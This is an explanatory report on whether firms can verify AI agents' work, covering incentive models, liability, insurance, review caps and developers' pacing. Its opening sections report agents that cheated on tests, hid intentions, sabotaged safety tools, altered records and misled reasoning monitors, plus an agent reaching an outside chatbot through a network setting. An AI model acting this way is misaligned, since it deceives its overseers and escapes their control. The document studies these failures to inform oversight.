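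Learning to cheat on tests can lead to other kinds of misbehavior. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding environments used in Claude's development. After the model learned to cheat on them, it hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

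Cheating also occurs in models that companies use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of that report, says that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. At that rate, eight of every 50 apparent successes would not be genuine. To find those eight, a firm would need tests that the agent hasn't seen, or a person who looks at how it got the result.

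An agent may also interfere with the information its reviewers depend on. In simulated workplaces, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a change to code, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a stand-in for a human colleague. Even a careful reviewer will reach the wrong conclusion from an altered record.

The PyPI incident shows how an agent's own account can mislead. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in simulations, but it retreated from that view in September. When its researchers reran the exercise from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but largely carried on unless the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning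 had been biased towards finishing the task.

Anthropic tested a newer set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, on three incidents. They caught two but missed the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning also misled them into concluding that no real system was at risk. A monitor that looks only at actions, such as an upload to a public site, would be harder to mislead.

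### If capability grows faster than checking

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes considered the most serious version of this problem for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

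A simple calculation shows why the reason for a low risk matters:

risk = chance the model attempts serious harm × chance it is able to succeed if nobody stops it × chance nobody stops it

With illustrative values of 5%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 0.025%. If a more capable model raises the middle figure to 50% and the others stay the same, the risk becomes 1.25%, fifty times as high. To bring it back down by checking alone, the developer would have to cut the last figure, the chance that nobody stops the model, from 50% to 1%. A more capable model may also be better at avoiding checks, which would raise that figure.

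The developer also has to notice when the middle figure changes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

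The first figure is no easier to measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for finding out whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has only taught the models to do well on them.

More capable models don't have to be worse behaved, however. When Anthropic recreated the hacking incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In the PyPI scenario, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate implies for real systems.

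Most firms' agents can't cause a catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies on a smaller scale. The payments company might let an agent work unsupervised on receipts because the agent has never managed to change anything in the refund system. The next model upgrade could remove that protection, even if nobody at the company changes the agent's instructions or access.

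## Would firms slow down on their own?

A firm has a reason to check its agents' work only if the check saves the firm more than it costs. When part of the damage from an error falls on other people, the firm will tend to check less than those people would want.

Suppose a task is worth 100 when done right. An agent gets 5% of its outputs wrong, and each error that escapes causes 500 in damage. A check costs 20 and catches 90% of errors, and the firm discards the faulty outputs. Without the check, society gains an average of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 70 per task. With it, society gains 95 − 0.005 × 500 − 20 = 72.5. Now suppose the firm bears only 200 of the 500 in damage, and customers or strangers bear the rest.

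| Average gain per task | Unchecked | Checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Society | 70 | 72.5 |
| Firm that bears 200 of the 500 | 85 | 74 |

The firm earns 11 more by skipping a check that society would want. In general, a check is worthwhile when

error rate × catch rate × loss per escaped error > cost of the check

For society, the left side is 0.05 × 0.9 × 500 = 22.5, which is more than the check's cost of 20. For the firm, it is only 9. The firm would start checking if it bore at least 444 of the 500. It would also start if a new automated test cut the cost of the check from 20 to 8, even with no change in who pays for errors.

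A firm can also skip a check that would have benefited it. If it believes that 1% of outputs are wrong when the true figure is 5%, the check seems to save only 4.5, even if the firm bears the full loss of 500. Catalini and colleagues mention Zillow, an American property company whose pricing algorithm systematically overvalued homes in 2021. Zillow was buying those homes itself, so it already had a strong incentive to price them accurately.

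Skipping checks also doesn't always mean deploying too fast. A firm that has run out of reviewers can release a task unchecked or leave it undone, and an undone task is worth nothing. In this example, an unchecked task is still worth 70 to society, so holding it back would waste that value. Leaving it undone is better for society only if an escaped error costs more than 1,900. If an error costs 2,000, society loses 5 on an unchecked task and gains 65 on a checked one, but a firm that bears only 200 of that cost still earns 85 by releasing the task unchecked.

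### A race between two costs

Catalini and colleagues extend this reasoning to an economy in which agents keep getting cheaper. In their model, the cost of automating task *i* is

c_A(i) = H(i) / [K × (A + D)]

H(i) is higher for tasks that depend on many details that are hard to measure, such as planning a business strategy. K is computing power, A is public knowledge and D is the firm's own data. Doubling the computing power halves the cost, and an agent takes over a task once the cost falls below a person's wage. The cost of verifying the task, c_H(i), is still w(S) × t(i) / S, or the checker's wage times the wait for the outcome, divided by the checker's experience. Computing power doesn't appear here, so more of it makes agents cheaper but leaves checking as expensive as ever. A firm can afford to verify a task if c_H(i) is below its budget. The two conditions sort tasks into four zones,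 shown here with possible examples:

| | The firm can afford to verify | The firm can't afford to verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents are cheaper than people | Safe Industrial Zone (fixing a bug that good tests cover) | Runaway Risk Zone (writing a ten-year investment plan) |
| People are cheaper than agents | Human Artisan Zone (mending a leaking pipe) | Pure Tacit Zone (choosing which young scientist to back) |

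The verifiable share is the proportion of agents' work that falls in the Safe Industrial Zone. Suppose agents are cheaper than people at 60 of a firm's 100 kinds of task, and the firm can afford to verify 45 of those. If agents do the same amount of each kind, the verifiable share is 75%. Better models might then make agents cheaper at 80 kinds, of which the firm can afford to verify 48. The firm can now verify three more kinds of task, but its verifiable share has fallen to 60%.

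Catalini and colleagues calculate the harm from unverified work as

harm = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

Here L is the amount of agent work, s is the share of it that can be verified, and τ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people want. If τ is 0.95 and L grows from 1,000 tasks to 3,000 while s falls from 75% to 60%, the harm rises nearly fivefold, from 12.5 to 60.

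A firm decides how much to spend on verification by comparing the cost with its own share of this harm. If it runs 10,000 tasks and τ is 0.95, raising the verifiable share by one percentage point prevents five bad outputs. A firm that loses 200 from each would pay up to 1,000 for that improvement, and one that loses 500 would pay up to 2,500. If firms lose nothing from bad outputs, they spend the minimum on verification. This is why Catalini and colleagues expect unverified deployment to become the profitable choice.

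They give two further reasons why firms would verify too little. A firm that works out how to verify a new kind of task creates tools and knowledge that its rivals can use, so it pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. If buyers can't tell whether work has been verified, they won't pay more for verified work, so careful sellers lose business to careless ones. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows about.

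Verification could also get harder as agents take over the work that junior staff used to learn from. In the model, experience settles at

S = (R + Q) / d

R is the share of time people spend on routine work, Q is the share they spend on deliberate practice, such as simulations, and d is the rate at which experience fades. With R at 0.5, Q at 0.1 and d at 0.1, S is 6. If agents take over enough routine work to cut R to 0.2, S falls to 3, and verifying each task costs twice as much at the same wage. To prevent this, people would have to spend 40% of their time practising. A single firm has little reason to pay for that much practice, since the people it trains can leave for a rival.

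Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaces people's work rather than assisting with it. This suggests firms are hiring fewer juniors, but a shortage of experts would take years to appear. The studies of doctors and programmers who relied on AI make it plausible that skills will fade or fail to form.

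The prediction also depends on what happens to wages. Elsewhere in the paper, Catalini and colleagues consider wages that rise faster than experience. In that case a less experienced checker costs less per task, so under their formula a loss of experience would make verification cheaper. Such a checker would presumably miss more errors, but the formula doesn't include them.

### Is unchecked work worthless?

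Catalini and colleagues count routine output as human work plus verified agent work, so an unverified task adds nothing in their model even if the agent did it perfectly, although such a task was worth 70 to society in the example above. The software company that doubled its pull requests let about a third of them through without human review, and quality did not get worse on the available measures. Real output can therefore grow faster than verification, which the model does not allow for agents' work.

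This assumption also makes it hard to explain why firms would deploy unverified agents. In the paper's sketch of a firm's profits, revenue depends only on verified output. A firm that could confine its agents to tasks it can check would do so, because other tasks would use computing power and bring in no revenue. Unverified deployment can be profitable only if somebody buys the work, either because it looks right or because it usually is right, in which case it has some value, contrary to the assumption.

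Verification depends on human time in this model partly because of how Catalini and colleagues define it. Once a machine can carry out a check, such as a unit test, they count it as ordinary execution, so the verification that remains needs people by definition. This is a reasonable way to study the remaining work, but it can't show how much of a firm's checking must stay human. They consider AI reviewers separately and assume that shared blind spots make these reviewers much less safe than they appear. But if two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, the second would still catch more than half of what the first missed at the correlations researchers have measured.

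Catalini and colleagues also don't estimate the model from data. They can show the direction of change under stated assumptions, such as a fixed budget for verification, but not how soon the problem will arise or how large it will be.

Their advice to firms is to tie the amount of agent work to what they can verify. They express the limit as

L ≤ X / [(1 − τ)(1 − s)]

where X is the most harm the firm will accept. A firm that accepts 50 bad outputs a month, with τ at 0.95 and a verifiable share of 50%, can run 2,000 tasks. If a better model raises τ to 0.99, the same firm can run 10,000 with the same reviewers. Even in the theory that makes most of verification, then, a safe pace also depends on how well the agents behave.

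### How prices can restrain agents

Market prices may discourage some misbehaviour by agents even without more checking. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent uses part of the capacity for the firm's work and diverts the rest to something the owner didn't ask for, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The agent cares about both the firm's profit and the score it gets from the diversion. It diverts capacity until

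m × (profit from one more unit of useful capacity) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

The right side is the gain in score from diverting one more unit. This gain shrinks as the diverted amount b grows, at a rate set by the constant b₀, and is larger if the agent puts more weight, ψ, on the score. On the left, m is the share of profit the firm expects to keep after allowing for a possible disaster.

When agents divert more, useful capacity becomes scarcer and therefore more valuable. In one of Pinter's examples, halving every firm's useful capacity would raise the profit from one more unit of it by 59% if wages stayed the same. But firms with less useful AI also want fewer engineers, so wages fall and turning AI work into products becomes cheaper. The profit from another unit then rises by 74% instead. An agent whose objective includes profit therefore has more to lose by diverting further, but this has no effect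 on an agent whose only objective is its test score.

Shared risk weakens the restraint. Pinter assumes that higher total diversion raises the chance of a common loss, such as a failure that spreads through systems many firms use. The loss reduces firms' profits but not the agents' scores. If agents expect a lot of diversion elsewhere, m falls, useful work becomes less rewarding, and they divert more themselves. In one example, the same economy can settle with about 3% or about 87% of its capacity diverted, depending on what agents expect. The example relies on extreme numbers, including a common loss that destroys 99% of output.

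When a firm decides how much AI capacity to buy, it allows for its own exposure to a common loss but ignores the small amount by which its purchase raises the chance of that loss. These small amounts add up across firms. In another of Pinter's examples, people would be best off with 14% less capacity than firms choose. In an economy with two industries, though, if device makers expand their use of AI, software becomes scarcer relative to devices and its price rises, which can draw software agents back to useful work. Firms may then buy too little AI for one of the industries.

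### Paying for checks by buying less AI

In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that doesn't do what the firm needs. Verification of intensity v reduces the weight an agent puts on its score from ψ to ψe^(−v), at a cost that grows with the square of v.

More verification reduces diversion, but it doesn't always make people better off. Each firm decides how much to verify assuming wages will stay the same. If all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, the firms compete for engineers to complement that work, and wages rise. Useful AI work then earns less than each firm expected, which partly reverses the reduction in diversion. Without shared risk, firms in this model would already be spending slightly too much on verification. When risk is shared, verification also makes a common loss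 less likely, and that benefit may or may not outweigh the effect of higher wages.

The answer is clearer if firms pay for the additional verification by buying slightly less AI capacity. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays the same while diversion falls. This then reduces the shared risk, which makes useful work more attractive and raises output a little. In Pinter's numerical example, firms start with about 1.2 units of capacity, of which agents divert 37%. For every 0.01 that firms add to v, they give up about 0.0054 units of capacity and diversion falls by about 0.0055 units, with no change in total spending.

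In this model, firms don't slow down on their own. Each has already chosen the mix of capacity and verification that earns it the most, so no firm would gain by acting alone to buy slightly less AI and check it more. People would be better off if all firms did this, because the shared risk would fall, but only many firms acting together can lower it.

Pinter's result applies to a narrower problem than the 5% error rate in the first example, because the model covers agents that divert resources but not agents that try to do the work and fail. The model also assumes that firms can always find enough qualified people to verify the work if they pay for it. The result concerns small shifts from the mix that firms would choose themselves, and a subsidy for verification could have different effects.

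Pinter had no data on how much capacity agents divert and instead asked four AI models for plausible values, three times each. Their central answers implied that agents would divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that the annual chance of a common loss would be 0.1% to 1.3%. Shared risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. But in two of the 36 scenarios the models supplied, the chance of a common loss was about 68% and 83%. All these figures rest on guesses by AI models, so they illustrate the theory without testing it.

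### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a firm bear more of the damage it causes, but partial liability may not change what it does. If half of the people who bear the other 300 in the first example sue and win full compensation, the firm bears 350 per error on average, still less than the 444 at which checking becomes worthwhile. More than 81% of the victims would have to win to reach that level. Many wouldn't sue, because they don't know that an agent caused the harm or because the loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. Liability also gives a firm too little reason to prevent losses larger than it can pay. A start-up with $5 million, for example, can't pay $100 million in damages.

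Insurance can pass on the incentive that liability creates but can't replace it. If the firm is liable for 200 per error, an insurer expects to pay out 10 per unchecked task and 1 per checked task. The firm won't spend 20 on a check to save 9 on its premium. If the firm were liable for the full 500, the discount could be 22.5, and the firm would check. The insurer also has to be able to tell whether the firm checks. If it charges careful and careless firms the same premium, an insured firm saves nothing by being careful.

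In 2026, American insurers increasingly excluded AI from their standard policies. Verisk, whose ISO division writes insurers' standard wording, introduced optional exclusions in January. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes one that removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. In July, a lawyer told the magazine that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the wording. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* defines generative AI broadly to include systems that can produce text or code, which would include most of today's agents. According to Jones Day (2026), the insurer Berkley went further with an exclusion it labels "absolute", although cyber or property policies may still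 cover some losses from AI.

When an insurer excludes AI losses, the firm bears more of them itself. That should make it more careful if it knows about the exclusion, but many firms apparently don't. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports insurance specialist Erin Kenneally's view that most companies haven't bought separate AI cover and that many have lost cover without realizing it. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the problem, because her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) tells insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked whether they're covered.

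Even a firm that reads its policy may not know whether it is covered. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a report that found no clear standard and warned that policies which don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also expects disputes over the new exclusions. For example, if an engineer approves an agent's faulty change, the insurer could blame the agent and the firm could blame the engineer. Until courts settle this, a firm can't be sure that having a person check the work will preserve its cover.

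Some companies are trying to sell checking and insurance together. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. An insurer that does the monitoring itself doesn't have to trust its customers' claims about how carefully they check. Catalini and colleagues expect sellers of AI to compete in a similar way, by guaranteeing results instead of just supplying software.

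They also warn that private insurers may be unable to cover the wider damage from very advanced systems. Insurers rely on few customers having losses at the same time, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect thousands at once. Insurers also can't price AI risk well without standard reports of failures, which firms have little reason to publish.

### Reputation, customers and rivals

Bad publicity can hurt a firm more than a court penalty would. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), an essay by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, recounts how the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing invented citations and other AI errors. The firm's own review missed the mistakes, and the opposing lawyers found them. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check a filing, but nobody may ever check an internal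 forecast or a rejected job application closely. The case also shows that reputation is a limited incentive, because the errors occurred at a firm with more to lose than most.

Firms do respond to incidents that become public, as Replit and Amazon did when they added safeguards to live systems. Both made the change after the harm occurred, and people could trace that harm to the firm.

Customers can get a firm to check work in advance if they bear the risk and can see whether it does. Suppose customers bear the other 300 in the first example. The check cuts their expected loss from 15 per task to 1.5, so they would pay up to 13.5 more for checked work. The firm needs only 11 more, because the check costs it 20 and saves it 9. Any price increase between those figures leaves both sides better off. Without an audit or a reliable record of the check, though, the firm could charge the higher price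 and skip the check. Strangers can't make such a bargain. For example, people who receive mistaken letters from a debt collector have no contract with it and no price to negotiate.

Competition can encourage or discourage checking. Careful firms can charge more if customers can see which firms check. Otherwise, a firm that skips the checks can charge up to 11 less per task and still earn as much as a careful rival. Catalini and colleagues think the pressure to cut back on safety is stronger among AI developers and among countries, where being ahead of the others matters most. Each cuts back for fear that the others will, and all end up with less safety than they would have chosen together.

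The open-source maintainers who restricted AI-written contributions had good reason to slow down. Many are volunteers who have to deal with any faults themselves, and they have no output target, unlike the company that set out to double its pull requests.

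## Should deployment be tied to verification capacity?

A firm can tie deployment to verification capacity in several ways, and some hold back far more work than others. The simplest is a daily cap on what agents produce:

outputs per day = reviewer-hours × target load / human hours per output

Suppose a firm has 30 reviewer-hours a day and each output takes 0.85 hours of human time, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's example, where half an hour is spent on review and the rest on later repairs. If the firm plans to fill 80% of its reviewers' time, the cap is 30 × 0.8 / 0.85, or about 28 outputs a day.

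The unused 20% keeps waits short. Assuming an eight-hour day, the same model's queueing formula gives an average wait of about an hour per output at 80% load. At 95% load, the firm could run 34 outputs a day, but the average wait would be almost five hours. Better agents also raise the cap. If 5% of outputs needed rework instead of 15%, each would take about 0.62 hours and the same reviewers could handle 39 a day.

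The firm can raise the cap further by checking fewer low-risk outputs. Suppose 70% of outputs are low-risk, such as summaries of internal meetings, and 5% of those contain an error that takes an hour to fix. If reviewers read one in ten, a low-risk output takes an average of 0.1 × 0.5 hours to read and 0.05 × 1 hour to fix, or 0.1 hours in total. With the other 30% taking 0.85 hours each, the average over all outputs falls to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.325 hours.

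| Rule | Human hours per output | Outputs a day | Released unread each day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review everything, 80% load | 0.85 | 28 | 0 |
| Review everything, 95% load | 0.85 | 34 | 0 |
| Review everything, better agents, 80% load | 0.62 | 39 | 0 |
| Read one in ten low-risk outputs, 80% load | 0.325 | 74 | 47 |

The 47 outputs that go unread each day contain two or three errors, which hardly matters for meeting summaries. Misclassified outputs matter more. If one in twenty of the supposedly low-risk outputs could do serious damage, two or three of them also go out unread every day. The firm would also be slow to notice a change in the error rate, because its reviewers read only about five low-risk outputs a day. If a model update raised the rate from 5% to 20%, they would go from finding one error every four days to finding one a day. If they needed a week of this to conclude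 that the rate had risen, nearly 50 faulty outputs would have gone out by then.

### Capping review time instead of outputs

A count of outputs is a crude measure, since one change to the refund system can take longer to read than ten changes to the help pages. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) caps reviewers' time instead. Naito designed the system for institutions that accept work from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and journals. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the jump to AI drafting. The preprint site arXiv limits the number of submissions, and since 2026 has allowed each person two a month.

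In Naito's design, an office first estimates how much work a submission will take. A program counts features such as claims, pages and cited references, and divides each count by the median for past submissions in the field. It raises any ratio below 1 to 1, then multiplies the ratios. With equal weights, a patent application with twice the usual claims, pages and references scores 8, and one with ten times the usual claims but few pages and references scores 10. The scoring takes none of the examiners' time because nobody has to judge the application's quality.

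The cap then limits the time examiners spend on review, for example to 100 hours a week. They take submissions in order, review each to the required depth and carry over what they haven't finished. People who send unusually many or unusually heavy submissions must spend some of their own time on each extra one, under a verified identity. Naito rules out charging a fee instead because one large enough to deter a rich company would shut out many others.

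Examiners therefore never have to hurry, but the backlog may still grow. With Q for the backlog in hours, A for the hours of work admitted each week and K for the cap,

Q next week = max(0, Q + A − K)

If 110 hours of work arrive every week and K is 100, the backlog grows by ten hours a week, and after a year a new submission waits more than five weeks. Naito prefers this backlog to skimmed reviews, because people can see a queue and argue about it but may not notice skimming. There is some evidence that reviewers do skim. In a study Naito cites, patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, which were on average less valid.

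To set K, Naito would plot reviewers' daily workload against errors found later, and keep the workload safely below the point where errors start to rise. Planted errors would show whether reviewing had since got worse.

Naito also shows why hiring can't prevent overload for long if the load compounds. With load growing 30% a year and capacity otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. In simulations with assumed values, the full design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. In most runs, that advantage disappeared if the design's effect on the load wore off within about six years.

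A firm that runs its own agents has an easier problem, because it decides how much they produce. It can stop them from starting new tasks once the review queue holds a day's work, which also saves reviewers from reading outdated changes. Naito excludes organizations that control their own volume from the design's scope, along with work that a machine can check. Such a firm can still borrow the cap on hours and the method for setting it.

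### Staged rollout and error budgets

A cap on review time takes no direct account of how well the agents are doing. Software operations teams have methods that do.

In a staged rollout, a firm releases a change to a small share of its users, waits, and expands only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the payments company has 100,000 customers and an agent's change charges one in 200 of them twice. A full release would overcharge about 500 people. A release to 1,000 customers would overcharge about five, and the chance that it would overcharge nobody, leaving the fault undetected, is less than 1%. But if the fault affects one customer in 50,000, there is only a 2% chance that any of the first 1,000 would be affected. Each stage also has to last as long as the fault takes to appear, so a one-week trial in March can't reveal a problem with year-end tax statements.

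An error budget ties the pace of deployment to how often errors occur. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, popularized the idea. If a service has to work 99.9% of the time, the other 0.1% is a budget that developers can use up on risky releases. Once it is gone, they stop releasing new features until the service is reliable again. A firm whose agents make 10,000 payments a month could adopt the same target and tolerate ten wrong payments. After the tenth, people would approve every payment for the rest of the month. Good agents would need little supervision, and a bad model update would soon use up the budget and slow the agents down.

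The error budget counts only the errors that somebody finds. If the firm finds half of its errors, ten recorded errors mean twenty real ones. A budget also makes no sense where one error is too many. A hospital can't wait for the year's tenth fatal prescription before it steps in, so for that kind of work the check has to come before the agent acts.

### Rules that already come close

Laws on human oversight mostly require checks without specifying how much checking capacity an organization needs. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, and to be able to detect and deal with anomalies. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a list, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing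 and border control. This rule is effectively a verification cap, because an organization can act on only as many matches as its staff can confirm.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems, without changing the oversight duties. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, according to 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*. The same article gives an estimated compliance cost of €29,300 per system per year. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* she calls the recent changes "more cosmetic than real".

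Naito makes almost the opposite complaint, that oversight laws set out what reviewers must do but not how their capacity should keep up with the volume of decisions. A bank can show that it has a trained overseer in charge whether that person handles 50 credit decisions a day or 5,000.

American bank supervisors have concentrated on checking the model rather than each output. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have people independent of a model's developers validate it, to examine the most important models most rigorously, and to review every model at least once a year. This suits a credit-scoring formula, which gives the same answer to the same data until somebody changes it. An agent may do the same task differently each time, and its supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year. A bank that validated every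 replacement before using it could adopt new models only as fast as it could check them, even if it set no limit on how much work each one did afterwards.

### How AI developers pace themselves

Developers of the most capable models have also started to slow down, but mostly in building models rather than in using them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve capabilities more slowly to give risk prevention time to keep up. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Anthropic delays next frontier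 Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment projects.

The six-week delay probably has little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effect at a median of two to three days in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), and thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is presumably this small because research continues during the delay, so the January run can use better methods than a November run could have. The estimate doesn't include what Anthropic gains in security.

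Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland estimates that this would matter more if the company kept it up throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's steps alongside an outline for legislation that includes a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this longer wait to postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

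Some critics want much more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

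OpenAI's approach is closer to a staged rollout. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Staff use gives a model access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI first tests how well it behaves and how easily people can monitor it.

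A firm that counts its reviewers should also find out how long they need to stop an agent once they have seen something wrong. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the agent's work stopped only after two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It now has a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

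Pacing the development of new models does little to help a firm that already has more agent output than it can check. Rojas notes that Anthropic's current models remain available, so the payments company has the same review queue in January as in November. The company could also halve its use of agents without affecting when the next model appears.

Pacing development and pacing use overlap inside the laboratories because they use their own models heavily. Anthropic's 14-day wait and OpenAI's review before staff use both limit use. Slower releases also help customers a little by giving them longer to test each model before another replaces it. A firm that needs 1,500 hours of checking to show that a model's error rate is below 0.1% would much rather do this once a year than four times.

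### What speaks for a limit

Harm to other people is the best reason to impose a rule on firms. In the incentive example, a firm bore only 200 of the 500 in damage from each error, so it skipped a check that was worthwhile for society as a whole. Better agents may not solve this because, as Naito points out, the number of serious failures is what matters to the people harmed. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% while output grows from 1,000 tasks to 10,000, errors rise from 10 to 50. The benefits also grow tenfold, but they often go to people other than those harmed.

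The risk of irreversible loss is a separate reason to wait. A clinic that waits can still deploy its agent next month, but it can't undo a leak of patients' records. How much the wait is worth depends on whether the clinic uses the time to inform its decision, for example by testing the agent on old cases, since otherwise it will face the same choice with the same information.

Firms can also learn from a small deployment before they risk a large one. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of earning a firm $4 million over four years and a 10% chance of having a hidden fault that would cost $20 million at full scale. Deploying it everywhere at once is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = $1.6 million on average. The firm could instead run the agent at 5% of full scale for three months. If the agent has no fault, the trial pushes about $0.24 million of earnings past the four years. If it has the fault, the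 firm loses $1 million instead of $20 million and shuts it down. Starting with the trial is therefore worth 0.9 × 3.76 − 0.1 × 1, or about $3.3 million, on average.

With these numbers, the trial pays if the fault would cost more than $2.25 million at full scale. Below that, the firm does better to deploy at once and fix the fault when it appears. The result also depends on three months being enough to reveal the fault. If they aren't, the firm gives up some earnings without finding it.

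These reasons support different rules. A trial run justifies a temporary limit, which the firm can lift once it has learned what it needs. An irreversible action calls for a check beforehand, even if the agent has long behaved well. Harm to outsiders may justify making firms pay for checks without limiting how much work their agents do. None of these reasons justifies delaying meeting summaries until someone has time to read them.

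### The price of waiting

A cap on deployment could do a lot of harm in medicine. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic system on simulated emergency cases, and the system is right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the hospital's doctors.

The hospital then sees 1,000 real emergency cases, and its rules let it use the system only on the 300 that somebody has time to check. If the accuracies carried over and checking changed nothing, patients would get 660 correct diagnoses (0.8 × 300 + 0.6 × 700). Without the limit, they would get 800. Amodei, who wants slower progress, gives his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later as a personal example of what delay can mean.

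The best reply is that the hospital can't know from a simulation whether it would get those 140 extra diagnoses. In a simulation, a wrong test harms no one, and doctors may not be able to call a specialist as they would at work. A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a better outcome for the patient. The hospital could find out by letting the system offer a second opinion on all 1,000 cases while doctors still decide. This is risky, since wrong advice has misled doctors in trials, but patients would get part of the benefit before anyone relied on the system alone. If the gap held up with real patients, the case for the limit would be weak, because the limit would cause more errors than it prevented.

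### Is human work checked any better?

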